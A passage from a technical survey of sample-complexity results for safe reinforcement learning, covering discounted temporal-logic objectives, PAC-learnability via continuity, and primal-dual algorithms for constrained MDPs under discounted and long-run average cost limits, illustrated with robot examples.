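The value of a policy is its expected score. For "always safe", this equals the success probability under expiring operators. When a formula combines several requirements, the best policy can be more surprising. Suppose a robot must never enter a wet patch but must eventually dock, and the only way to the dock is through the patch, so no policy can satisfy the ordinary LTL formula. Under discounted LTL with γ = 0.99, a robot that enters the patch at step n and docks one step later scores the lower of 1 − γⁿ and γⁿ⁺¹. Its best policy is to wait about 68 steps and then cross the patch, for a score of almost 0.5. This formula is therefore unsuitable if the patch is strictly forbidden.

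The robot in this example has to count its waiting steps, and the count it needs grows as γ approaches 1. If a formula uses several discount factors, an agent may need to count without limit. In the paper's example, an agent leaves its starting state after a random delay and must then decide how long to stay in a second state before moving to a third. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the best stay is about 69 steps if there was no delay, 127 after a delay of 10 steps and 475 after a delay of 50. Because the delay has no upper limit, no policy with finite memory is optimal.

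A nearly optimal policy needs only finite memory, and a PAC algorithm can find one in three steps:

1. Choose T so that γᵀ is at most ε, where γ is the largest discount factor in the formula. Events after step T can then change the score by at most ε.
2. Add the full record of labels seen so far, such as "safe" or "docked", to the state, and end each episode after T steps.
3. Give the score of this record as a reward at the end, and run a PAC algorithm for episodes of length T.

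With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, T is 459. Even with a single true-or-false label, there are 2⁴⁵⁹ possible records, or about 10¹³⁸. The algorithm is therefore impractical, although its existence proves that learning is possible.

If all operators share one discount factor, the paper constructs a finite reward machine whose discounted reward equals the formula's score on every run. An optimal policy then needs only finite memory, and standard algorithms for discounted reward can learn a near-optimal one. For "always safe", the machine pays 1 − γ per step in "clean" and nothing in "failed". A run that first fails at step n receives

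(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = 1 − γⁿ.

For an "or" formula, the machine runs the two component machines side by side and tracks the difference between their totals. After t steps, either component can add at most γᵗ to its total. Once one total is ahead by at least γᵗ, the other cannot overtake it, so the machine drops the component with the lower total.

### Continuity as a general test

All these learnable requirements are continuous, as Yang and colleagues define the term. An objective that gives each run a score is continuous if, for every ε above zero, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for their first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The beginning of a run therefore nearly determines its score, and the same H works for all runs.

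| Objective | Largest difference between runs that agree for H steps | Continuous? |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward, with rewards from 0 to 1 | γᴴ/(1 − γ) | yes |
| Safe for 1,000 steps | 0 once H covers all 1,000 steps | yes |
| Discounted "always safe" | γᴴ | yes |
| Never fail | 1 for every H | no |

Yang and colleagues prove that continuous objectives are PAC-learnable by turning the objective into a reward at the end of an episode:

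1. Choose H so that runs that agree for H steps have scores within ε/3 of each other.
2. Replace the score of each run with the score of a run that has the same first H steps and then repeats one fixed state and action forever. This changes the score by at most ε/3.
3. Treat the history so far as the state, give the new score as a reward at step H, and run a PAC algorithm with an allowed error of ε/3.

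The learned policy is then within ε of optimal. The algorithm contributes an error of up to ε/3, and changing the scores contributes up to ε/3 for the learned policy and up to ε/3 for the best policy. The published proof accounts for only two of these three errors, but using ε/3 for each corrects this without affecting the theorem. The theorem guarantees that a finite number of samples is enough, but that number may be large because the number of histories can grow exponentially with H.

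To run this procedure, a program must find H and calculate the scores. It can do both if the objective is computable, meaning that a program can read a run step by step and calculate its score to any requested accuracy. Every computable objective is also continuous. A PAC algorithm for a computable objective therefore needs only finite computation and a finite number of samples.

An objective can be learnable without being continuous, and Yang and colleagues give an example. Their objective gives a score of 0 to the sequence abaabaaab…, in which the blocks of a's keep getting longer, and 1 to every other sequence. Other sequences can match this one for any finite number of steps and still score 1, so the objective isn't continuous. But a memoryless policy in a finite environment has zero probability of producing exactly this sequence, so a learner can choose any such policy without taking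 any samples. For LTL formulas, being learnable and being continuous are equivalent, because a formula whose only scores are 0 and 1 is continuous exactly when it is finitary.

Yang and colleagues also apply the test to the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues. With fixed discount factors, the scheme's objective is computable and therefore PAC-learnable. This is consistent with the impossibility results because the learner lacks the information needed to choose discount factors that make the scheme agree with the original formula.

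Expiring operators pass the test too, although nesting can make H much larger. The proof uses the fact that if all operators expire at the same step, later events cannot affect the result. With one operator that expires with probability 0.01 per step, 459 steps are enough for ε = 0.01. Two such operators expire together with probability only 0.0001 per step, so the proof requires about 46,000 steps.

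### Is the weaker requirement the right one?

A guarantee for a different requirement may not carry over to the original one. If the horizon is too short, the learner may prefer a small risk at every step to a larger one at the start, as in the choice between options A and B. Lengthening the horizon helps, but the learner cannot tell when it is long enough. Yang shows that if the learner chooses from a finite set of deterministic policies and keeps increasing the horizon H, near-optimal policies for H-step safety eventually become near-optimal for "never fail" as well. The H at which this happens depends on the environment, so the result is again learning in the limit, not a PAC guarantee.

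People usually defend H-step safety by pointing out that no system operates forever. Dann and Brunskill (2015) note in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* that many agents work for a limited time, such as when tutoring students for an exam or handling customer service requests. If a robot will be retired after ten million steps, its designer can set H to ten million and state how much avoidable risk is acceptable over that period. H-step safety is then the actual requirement, not an approximation. If the designer doesn't know how long the robot will operate, they can set H to the longest plausible period, because a robot that survives that long has also survived every shorter period.

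This reply is convincing when the tolerance is moderate. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the minimum in the two-room example is 114 service lives of testing, which a simulator or a large fleet may be able to provide. But if 1,000 robots will use the same policy, and the designer wants at most a 1% chance that any of them fails, each robot's failure probability can be only about 0.00001. The minimum then rises to about 115,000 service lives, 115 times as much experience as the whole fleet will ever accumulate in operation.

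## How many samples does a limit on discounted cost require?

A designer can also weaken "never fail" by limiting the expected discounted cost of failures. If the learned policy is allowed to exceed the limit slightly, a fixed number of samples is enough in every environment. If it isn't allowed to exceed the limit at all, the number depends on how far below the limit a policy can keep the cost, which depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

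The discounted constrained MDP has two rewards, each between 0 and 1 per step: a task reward r and a safety reward c. Write V_r(π) and V_c(π) for their expected discounted totals under a policy π. The designer sets a threshold b, and the learner has to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≥ b.

A cost limit fits this form if c is 1 minus the cost of each step. Keeping the discounted cost at or below L then means keeping V_c at or above 1/(1 − γ) − L. The safety margin ζ, also called the Slater constant, is the highest achievable V_c minus b, which is how far the safest policy's discounted cost falls below the limit.

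### Why a limit differs from a fixed penalty

Suppose a machine has one state and two actions. The risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the safe action has a reward and a cost of 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, total discounted reward and cost can each be at most 100. The designer limits the discounted cost to 30, which is an average of 0.3 per step. If a policy takes the risky action with probability q at each step, its expected discounted reward and cost are both 100q, so the best policy uses the largest q the limit allows, which is 0.3.

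If the designer instead subtracts a penalty of λ per unit of cost from the reward, the same policy has value 100q(1 − λ). For λ below 1 the best policy always takes the risky action, and for λ above 1 it never does. At λ = 1 all values of q tie. No penalty makes q = 0.3 the unique optimum, just as none singled out the coin toss in the staircase example. This is because every ordinary discounted MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, so a randomising policy can at best tie with it. A constrained MDP also has an optimal memoryless policy, but that policy may have to randomise.

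The right penalty does give the right value, however. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, prove this for problems in which some policy beats the threshold with room to spare. For each λ ≥ 0, take the maximum over all policies of

V_r(π) + λ(V_c(π) − b).

The smallest of these maxima equals the highest reward that any policy can earn within the limit. For the machine, the maximum falls from 100 at λ = 0 to 30 at λ = 1 and then rises again. The policy with q = 0.3 earns this reward of 30. An algorithm can therefore search for the λ with the smallest maximum, but it still has to construct a policy that respects the limit.

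### Alternating between policy and penalty

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, solve both problems with a primal-dual algorithm, which alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ. The algorithm needs a generative model and has five steps.

1. Draw N next states for every state-action pair, and use the observed frequencies as a model of the environment.
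2. Add a tiny random amount to each task reward, and replace the threshold b with a slightly different one, b′.
3. Starting with λ = 0, find the best policy in the model for the single reward r + λc. This is an ordinary MDP, so any standard solver will do.
4. Compute the policy's safety value in the model, V̂_c, and change λ to λ − η(V̂_c − b′), where η is a small step size. This raises λ if the policy falls short of the threshold and lowers it otherwise. Keep λ between 0 and a fixed maximum, and round it to a grid.
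5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for T rounds, and output a mixture of the T policies. To use the mixture, pick one of them uniformly at random before the run begins and follow it throughout.

In the machine example, b is 70. Suppose that η is 0.001 and b′ equals b. At λ = 0 the solver chooses the risky action, which has a safety value of 0, so λ rises by 0.07 per round. After 15 rounds λ is 1.05, and the solver switches to the safe action. The safe action has a safety value of 100, so λ falls by 0.03 per round until the solver switches back. From then on λ stays close to 1. The rises and falls balance only if the solver chooses the risky action in three rounds out of ten, so the mixture has almost exactly the right expected cost when T is large.

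Under this mixture, about 30% of runs take the risky action at every step and the rest never take it. Randomising at each step with q = 0.3 would give the same expected cost but spread it roughly evenly across runs. The two are equivalent under a limit on expected cost, but the operator of a fleet might care a great deal about the difference.

All the sampling happens in step 1, so extra rounds require only more computation. The alternating scheme also needs fewer samples. Vaswani and colleagues point out that a guarantee for an arbitrary constrained-MDP solver, run on the same kind of model, would need on the order of S²A/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, because the proof has to control the error in every transition probability. The random amounts in step 2 and the grid in step 4 allow a finer analysis that removes a factor of S, because they ensure that each ordinary MDP has a clear best action in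 every state and that there are only finitely many such MDPs to consider.

### The price of full compliance

Relaxed feasibility requires the learned policy to have a task value within ε of the best and a safety value of at least b − ε. Strict feasibility has the same condition on the task value but requires a safety value of at least b.

For relaxed feasibility, the algorithm lowers the threshold in the model by 3ε/8, because otherwise a small estimation error could make the true optimal policy appear to violate the constraint. For strict feasibility, the algorithm must raise the threshold from b to b′ = b + Δ, so that a policy that meets b′ in the model also meets b in the real environment.

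Raising the threshold sacrifices some reward. To see how much, take the best policy within the original limit and mix it with the safest policy, choosing the safest one with probability Δ/ζ. The safest policy beats b by ζ, so the mixture beats b by at least Δ. It loses at most Δ/(ζ(1 − γ)) in task reward, because no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ). To keep this loss below ε, the learner needs

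Δ ≤ ε(1 − γ)ζ.

The learner must then estimate safety values to within about Δ instead of about ε. The best methods need on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³Δ²) samples for that, and substituting for Δ gives the strict bound. Up to constants and logarithms, Vaswani and colleagues prove that the following numbers of samples are enough:

- relaxed feasibility: SA/((1 − γ)³ε²)
- strict feasibility: SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

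The relaxed bound is the same as for an unconstrained MDP. The table gives both bounds for SA = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 (1% of the largest possible return).

| Requirement | Safety margin ζ | Samples per state-action pair | Total samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | any | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| Strict | 10 | 10⁸ | 10¹¹ |
| Strict | 1 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ |

These figures show how the requirements scale and are not usable as sample budgets. The constants and logarithms in the published proof would multiply the relaxed figure by more than 100,000. The algorithm would also have to solve 10⁸ ordinary MDPs, because the relaxed proof requires about 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε⁴) rounds even without constants.

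The powers of 1 − γ depend partly on the units. Both ε and ζ are discounted totals, and multiplying them by 1 − γ turns them into averages per step. In those units, the relaxed bound is SA/((1 − γ)ε²) and the strict bound is SA/((1 − γ)ε²ζ²), so the strict bound is 1/ζ² times the relaxed one. That is about 11 times for the machine, whose margin is 0.3 per step, and 10,000 times for a margin of 0.01. The strict bound for long-run average cost in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) contains the same factor of 1/(ε²ζ²).

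### Why a better algorithm cannot avoid the price

Vaswani and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a single choice between two options. The first has a task value of 1/(1 − γ) and a safety value of b − ζ, while the second has a task value of 0 and a safety value of b + ζ. The best policy chooses each with probability 1/2, which gives a task value of 50 when γ is 0.99.

Suppose ζ is 1 and the learner's estimates are all exact except the second option's safety value, which is 0.1 too low. This option then appears to exceed the threshold by only 0.9, so the learner chooses it with probability 1/1.9, or about 53%. This lowers the task value by 2.6. With ζ = 10, the same error lowers it by only 0.25. If the estimate is instead 0.1 too high, the learner chooses the second option too rarely and violates the constraint.

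The full proof uses a family of SA + 1 environments that differ in which action, if any, has a slightly higher chance of staying in a rewarding state. The resulting safety values differ by about ε(1 − γ)ζ, and confusing two of the environments costs at least ε in task value. Ruling out such a difference for one action takes on the order of

log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ · (ε(1 − γ)ζ)²)

samples, and the learner has to check all SA of them. The product matches the strict upper bound. The theorem holds for γ close enough to 1 and for small enough ε and δ.

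Since ζ depends on the transition probabilities, the strict bound does not give one sample size that works in every environment. An engineer who knows a lower limit on ζ can fix the sample size in advance. Otherwise, the learner can estimate ζ first. Vaswani and colleagues give a procedure that repeatedly halves its allowed error and stops when the estimated margin is at least nine times that error. The procedure needs about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) samples, or 10⁹ in the example with ζ = 1, which adds little to the 10¹³ for the main task. It stops with high probability whenever ζ is above zero, whereas no stopping rule for "never fail" is both reliable and certain to stop.

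### A failure budget of zero

A designer who wants no failures might set the cost limit to L = 0. Since expected cost cannot be negative, even the safest policy has no margin below this limit, so ζ is 0. The strict bound divides by ζ², so it becomes infinite. This is an inference from the formula, because Vaswani and colleagues state their strict theorems only for ζ above zero. The procedure for estimating ζ also fails, because an estimated margin near zero never reaches nine times the allowed error.

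The example with two rooms, one with a hidden fault, supports the inference. The robot's expected cost is exactly zero only if it never spends a step in the faulty room, and no fixed number of samples is enough to tell which room that is. Discounting does not help, because it reduces the cost of a step in that room but never to zero.

Relaxed feasibility remains learnable with a budget of zero, since its bound does not contain ζ. But the designer has to choose ε, the allowed excess cost, with care. If a failure has a cost of 1 and can happen only once, ε = 1 permits a policy that is certain to fail. Lowering ε to 0.001 would raise the sample count in the example from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵.

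Small positive budgets also require many samples, at least in the worst case. The one-trip staircase robot's safest policy never falls, so with a budget of 0.01, ζ is 0.01. For γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, the strict formula then gives about 8 × 10¹¹ samples.

A direct test needs far fewer samples than the general bound. Suppose the engineer sends the robot along each route 5,000 times and calculates a 95% upper limit on each route's risk. The robot then takes the short route as often as these limits permit. If we ignore the discount on the cost of a fall, there is at least a 90% probability that this policy stays within the budget and loses less than 1 in reward. The direct test works because the engineer knows that only the choice in the hall matters, whereas the general bound has to cover environments in which any of the SA actions might be the one that matters.

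### Several constraints

A robot may have to respect separate limits on falls, battery use and noise. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extend the algorithm to m constraints by giving each its own λ. Up to logarithms, their bounds are

- relaxed feasibility: m · SA/((1 − γ)³ε²)
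- strict feasibility: m³ · SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

The margin ζ is now the largest margin that a single policy can keep on every constraint at once. It can therefore be small even when two limits are each easy to meet separately. For example, the route farthest from the stairs may use the most battery.

Buckley and colleagues say that the m³ factor in their bound may not be optimal. They compare the bound with an earlier strict one by Bai and colleagues, which grows linearly with m but has (1 − γ)⁶ in the denominator. At γ = 0.99, the newer bound is smaller only when there are fewer than ten constraints.

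The mixing argument also suggests that the factor is too high. Choosing the safest policy with probability Δ/ζ improves every constraint by Δ at once, so the loss in reward does not grow with m. The published proof instead allows for a separate loss from each constraint, so Δ must be m times smaller and the number of samples m² times larger.

### Environments too large for a table

When an environment has millions of states, a learner can't sample every state-action pair. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, assume that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. The learner samples only a small set of representative pairs. Its bounds do not contain S or A:

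- relaxed feasibility: d²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²)
- strict feasibility: d²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²)

With 20 features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the relaxed bound is 4 × 10¹⁰ samples, compared with 10⁹ for a table with 1,000 state-action pairs. By these bounds, using features reduces the number of samples only in environments with more than 40,000 pairs. The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) may be an artefact of the proof, since the known lower bound for unconstrained problems of this kind is d²/((1 − γ)³ε²). For small environments, the same method matches the bounds of Vaswani and colleagues without building a model of the transition probabilities.

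### Learning from episodes

All these results assume a generative model. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, instead study a learner that acts in episodes of H steps, with undiscounted totals and transition probabilities that may change from step to step. They prove that the following numbers of episodes are enough, up to logarithms:

- relaxed feasibility: SAH³/ε²
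- strict feasibility: SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)

These rates are the same as those with a generative model, with H in place of 1/(1 − γ), but they are in episodes instead of single samples. For SA = 1,000, H = 100 and ε = 1, the relaxed bound is 10⁹ episodes, or 10¹¹ steps.

At the start of each episode, the learner alternates between updating the policy and the penalty, as before. To encourage exploration, it overestimates the rewards of rarely tried actions and underestimates their costs. Underestimated costs could make a forbidden policy look acceptable, so for strict feasibility the learner lowers its cost limit by ζε/(2H). It updates its model only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. This keeps the number of different models small, which makes the statistical analysis tighter. The learner outputs a mixture of the policies from all episodes. The strict guarantee applies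 to this mixture, so individual episodes may exceed the limit during learning.

Liu and colleagues argue that their strict bound is optimal because a generative model can simulate episodes, so an online learner cannot beat the generative-model lower bound. Each episode uses H samples, however, so converting that lower bound directly gives only SAH⁴/(ε²ζ²) episodes, a factor of H below their bound. The extra factor is plausible because the transition probabilities may change at every step, but the simulation argument alone does not establish it.

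### From expected cost to the probability of failure

A designer may choose a cost limit because standard algorithms can handle it, while really wanting to limit the probability of failure. Paternain and colleagues show when the first implies the second. Let α be the acceptable probability of failure during the first T steps. By the inequality of Wachi and colleagues, the probability of failure by step T is at most the expected number of unsafe steps up to then. Discounting gives each of these steps a weight of at least γᵀ, so

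P(failure by step T) ≤ (expected discounted number of unsafe steps) / γᵀ.

A cost limit of αγᵀ is therefore enough. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the limit is 0.0037 for a mission of 100 steps but only 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ for one of 1,000 steps. A cost limit of 0.01 ensures a failure probability of at most 2.7% over 100 steps, but it gives no guarantee for missions longer than 458 steps. Option B has a discounted cost of 0.0099, so it meets this limit even though it is certain to fail eventually.

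Tight limits also require more samples, because ζ cannot exceed the limit. For a mission of 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, the strict formula gives at least 5 × 10²⁵ samples in the example with SA = 1,000 and ε = 1. Raising γ to 0.999 relaxes the limit to 0.0037. With ε = 10, which is again 1% of the largest possible return, the formula then gives about 7 × 10²⁰ samples. That is still far too many to be practical, but the reduction is a reason to choose γ to suit the length of the mission.

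The conversion can also exclude acceptable policies, because Paternain and colleagues count every step outside the safe set. A robot that fails at the start in 0.1% of runs and never recovers has a discounted cost of 0.1 at γ = 0.99, far above the limit of 0.0037, although its failure probability is well below 1%. To guarantee that the limit is achievable, their theorem therefore requires that some policy have a lifetime failure probability of at most αγᵀ(1 − γ), or 0.000037 for the 100-step mission. If the designer adds a memory state and counts only the first failure, a lifetime failure probability of 0.0037 is enough.

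Another option is to constrain the probability itself, and *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a primal-dual algorithm that does this. For a mission of known length H, the memory state also allows an exact conversion. With a cost of 1 for the first failure, none for later ones, and no discounting, the expected total cost equals the probability of failing within H steps. The bounds for learning from episodes then apply to that probability. If a perfectly safe policy exists and the designer accepts a 1% risk over 100 steps, ζ is 0.01. For SA = 1,000 and ε = 1, the strict bound is then 10¹⁷ episodes.

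## What changes when the limit is on long-run average cost?

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) points out that a policy can meet a limit on discounted cost and still exceed the equivalent limit on long-run average cost. Suppose a machine may emit at most 0.3 units of pollution per step, which corresponds to a discounted limit of 30 at γ = 0.99. If it emits nothing for 500 steps, then its filter fails permanently and it emits one unit per step, its discounted emissions are 0.66, but its long-run average is 1.

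An average-cost limit excludes this machine, but it makes it harder to state how many samples are needed. The bounds for discounted cost depend on the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which the designer chooses. The average criterion has no γ, so the time scale in a sample bound has to come from the environment.

### Diameter, bias span and transient time

The patrol robot illustrates the three time scales that researchers use most. It goes from the hall to the dock by the short route (one step, with a 2% risk of falling) or the long route (ten steps), and then returns to the hall in one step. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for each step that begins in the dock, and that after a fall it climbs back to the hall in one step.

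The diameter D is the longest expected travel time between any two states when the robot uses the fastest policy for each trip. Here the longest trip is from the first corridor position to the bottom of the stairs. The robot needs ten steps to return to the hall through the dock, and then 99 steps on average before it falls, so D is 109.

The bias of a state measures the advantage of starting there, as the expected sum of all future differences between the reward and its long-run average. The bias span, usually written H (not the episode length here), is the difference between the highest and lowest bias under the optimal policy. The optimal policy takes the short route and earns 0.49 per step. The best starting state is the dock, worth 0.51 more than the hall, and the worst is the first corridor position, worth 3.90 less than the hall, so H is 0.51 + 3.90 = 4.41.

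A state is transient under a policy if the robot eventually leaves it for good. The transient time B is the longest expected time a run spends in such states, over all starting states and deterministic memoryless policies. Under the short-route policy, a robot that starts in the corridor leaves it within nine steps and never returns, so B is 9.

The numbers change if a fallen robot stays down:

| After a fall | Risk per short trip | Diameter D | Bias span H | Transient time B |
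|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs back | 0.02 | 109 | 4.4 | 9 |
| Climbs back | 0.000001 | 2 million | 4.5 | 9 |
| Stays down | 0.02 | infinite | 0.9 | 109 |
| Stays down | 0.000001 | infinite | 0.9 | 2 million |

Zurek and Chen (2024) recall in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* that H is never larger than D. It can be much smaller, because the diameter includes trips that no sensible policy would make, such as deliberately going to the bottom of the stairs. If falls are permanent, the hall and the dock become transient under the short-route policy, because the robot will eventually fall and never return to them. B then includes all the time before that fall.

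Older bounds often used the longest mixing time of any policy, which is infinite if even one policy makes the robot's movement periodic. The short route is such a policy when the robot can climb back, because the robot is then in the hall at every second step.

### Whether mistakes can be undone

An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy eventually gets from one to the other, or equivalently, if its diameter is finite. The MDP of the robot that climbs back is communicating. A weakly communicating MDP may also contain states that every policy leaves for good, such as a delivery ramp that the robot uses only on its first day. In both classes, the best long-run average is the same from every starting state because the agent can recover from any early mistake.

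In a general MDP, also called multichain, a single policy can have several closed groups of states, and chance or the starting state determines which group a run ends in. Some theorems need narrower classes. In a unichain MDP, every deterministic policy has only one closed group. In an ergodic MDP, every policy keeps returning to every state.

An MDP with a permanent failure state is weakly communicating only if every policy eventually fails. Most average-reward theorems cover only weakly communicating MDPs, so they do not apply to environments where failure is permanent but avoidable.

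### Sample bounds without a cost limit

For weakly communicating MDPs, Zurek and Chen proved in 2024 that about SAH/ε² samples from a generative model are enough to come within ε of the best average reward. Their method solves a discounted problem with γ close to 1. This works because a policy's discounted reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, differs from its average reward by at most (1 − γ) times its bias span. They set

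1 − γ = ε/(12H)

and solve the discounted problem with an allowed error of H, which is only ε/12 per step.

With these settings, the general discounted bound of 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples per state-action pair gives H/ε³. Zurek and Chen improved this bound by using the fact that the optimal policy's discounted reward varies between states by only about H, rather than 1/(1 − γ). The discounted problem then needs about H/((1 − γ)²ε²) samples per pair, which becomes H/ε² with the same settings. For the robot that climbs back, with ε = 0.01, this reduces the number of samples per pair from 4.4 million to 44,000, before constants and logarithms.

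For general MDPs, Zurek and Chen choose γ using B + H instead of H, because a discounted learner can need a long horizon even when the bias span H is 0. In one of their examples, a risky action earns 1 per step but leads with probability p to a state that earns nothing forever, while a safe action earns 0.5 per step forever. The safe action is better in the long run, and H is 0. Even given the exact value of p, a discounted learner chooses the risky action until its effective horizon exceeds 1/p + 1 steps. Zurek and Chen prove an upper bound of SA(B + H)/ε² and a lower bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors.

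Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, removed the remaining gap for communicating MDPs. They analysed the simplest method, which estimates the transition probabilities and solves the resulting model. It needs on the order of

SAH · log(SA/δ)/ε²

samples if it solves a discounted problem with a suitable γ, and SAD · log(SA/δ)/ε² if it maximises the average directly. No method that fixes in advance how often to sample each pair can improve on these worst-case rates by more than a constant factor.

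The discounted version needs an upper limit on H to choose γ. Zurek and Chen showed in 2024 that a learner cannot always get this limit from samples. For any number of samples, there are two environments that the learner cannot reliably tell apart, one with a span of 1 and the other with an arbitrarily large span. But a learner can do without the limit. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) reached the diameter-based rate without prior knowledge, and Zurek and Chen reached the span-based rate without it in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025). The 2025 algorithms accept either a fixed number of samples or a target accuracy.

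General MDPs are left to future work. Given a target accuracy, no algorithm that always stops can be reliable on them, because a reliable one would also solve the two-room problem with a hidden fault, which no such algorithm can do reliably.

### Adding the cost limit

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Yukuan Wei, Xudong Li and Lin Yang added the constraint that the learner must keep an average safety reward at or above b while maximising the average reward. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so ε and the safety margin ζ are now amounts per step. A limit of L on average cost corresponds to b = 1 − L.

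As with discounted cost, the learned policy is a mixture, from which the agent draws one deterministic policy at the start of each run. An optimal mixture never needs more than two policies. Without mixtures, there may be no optimal policy. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) gives an example with two states. Staying in state 1 earns a safety reward of 1, staying in state 2 earns a task reward of 1, and switching earns nothing. The average safety reward must be at least 1/2. A memoryless policy that switches very rarely can earn an average task reward of almost 1/2, but it can always earn more by switching even less often.

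A mixture earns exactly 1/2 by staying in state 1 in half of all runs and moving permanently to state 2 in the other half. The limit then holds only on average across runs, and half of the runs break it permanently.

The theorems of Wei and colleagues assume the following:

- The learner has a generative model and knows both reward functions.
- It has an upper limit on B, as defined above.
- It has an upper limit on H, which is now the largest bias span of any deterministic memoryless policy, for either reward.
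- For strict feasibility, it has a positive lower limit on ζ.
- Under every such policy, the random variation in discounted value accumulates to at most a constant times √(B + H)/(1 − γ).

The last condition is technical and probably mild, since Zurek and Chen's variance arguments for optimal policies seem to extend to other policies.

The algorithm is the primal-dual method for discounted cost, with γ close to 1 and all totals multiplied by 1 − γ. For relaxed feasibility, it sets 1 − γ = ε/(16(B + H)) and lowers the threshold by ε/4. For strict feasibility, it sets

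1 − γ = εζ/(128(B + H)).

The factor εζ comes from the need to leave room for errors.

1. As with discounted cost, the learner raises the threshold by an amount Δ, at a price of about Δ/ζ in reward. The algorithm uses Δ = εζ/32, which keeps this loss well below ε.
2. Replacing averages with discounted values causes an error of up to (1 − γ)H. The chosen γ keeps this error to at most Δ/4.
3. The estimation error and the error of the primal-dual method are also at most Δ/4 each. All three together are smaller than Δ, so the learned policy meets the original threshold.

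H alone would be enough for step 2. B appears because the estimation theorem requires an effective horizon of at least B + H. Estimating values to within Δ/4 takes about (B + H)/Δ² samples per state-action pair, which leads to the following bounds, up to constants and logarithms:

- relaxed feasibility: SA(B + H)/ε²
- strict feasibility: SA(B + H)/(ε²ζ²)

The constants are large. The error of Δ/4 alone contributes a factor of 128², or about 16,000. With ε = ζ = 0.1, the primal-dual method in the proof may need up to 4 × 10¹² rounds, each of which solves an ordinary MDP.

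The lower bounds show that the factor 1/ζ² is unavoidable. One proof uses weakly communicating environments with slow parts, which the agent leaves with a probability of about 1/D per step. Changing one of these probabilities by about εζ/D changes which policies are acceptable. Detecting a change of x in a small probability q takes about q/x² samples, which here is D/(ε²ζ²), and the learner has to check on the order of SA state-action pairs. H is proportional to D in these environments, so the lower bound on the total number of samples is on the order of SAH/(ε²ζ²).

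That bound applies even to adaptive learners, which decide where to sample as the data come in. The corresponding bound for B, SAB/(ε²ζ²), covers only learners that sample every pair equally often, so an adaptive learner might need fewer samples when B is the larger quantity.

### A finite bound with no ceiling

These bounds may seem to contradict the proof that no fixed number of samples is enough to learn "never fall". If a robot has a cost of 1 at every step after it falls, its expected long-run average cost is the probability that it ever falls. A limit of 0.005 then allows a fall in at most one run in 200, and the theorems show that this limit is learnable.

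B depends on the transition probabilities. An action that leads to permanent failure with probability p per step has a transient time of about 1/p. B is finite in every environment, but because p can be arbitrarily small, no single number covers all environments. An engineer who supplies a limit on B therefore assumes that very slow failures don't occur, and the guarantee is invalid if that limit is too low.

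The table applies the bounds to the patrol robot with a cost limit of 0.005 and ε = 0.01. The long route never causes a fall, so ζ is 0.005. The last two columns omit constants and logarithms.

| After a fall | Risk per short trip | B + H | Relaxed, per pair | Strict, per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs back | 0.02 | 13.4 | 1.3 × 10⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁹ |
| Climbs back | 0.000001 | 13.5 | 1.4 × 10⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁹ |
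| Stays down | 0.02 | 218 | 2.2 × 10⁶ | 8.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Stays down | 0.000001 | 4 million | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |

Making falls rarer hardly changes the number of samples needed if the robot can climb back up, but multiplies it by about 18,000 if it cannot. The learner can test recovery directly by placing a simulated robot at the bottom of the stairs and measuring how long it takes to climb back up. If recovery takes one step, a risk of falling that is too small to appear in the data is also too small to affect the average cost much. But if the robot never climbs back up, even the smallest risk of falling eventually determines the whole average.

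Recovery can be arbitrarily slow even in communicating MDPs, so restricting the problem to them does not give a PAC guarantee either. The lower bound of SAD · log(SA/δ)/ε² grows without limit as the diameter D grows.

### Learning from one continuing run

Many systems that run continuously have no simulator and no resets, so the learner has a single run of T steps. Researchers measure its total shortfall in reward (the regret) and in safety reward (the violation). If both totals grow as √T, the average shortfalls per step shrink as 1/√T. Ignoring constant factors, each average is 0.001 after a million steps, compared with 0.01 if the totals grow as T^(2/3). No algorithm can guarantee low regret in every MDP, because the agent may get trapped before it has learned what to avoid.

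*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022) gave the first algorithms with proven guarantees for weakly communicating MDPs with cost limits. The table shows how the rates have improved, giving only their dependence on T and omitting logarithms.

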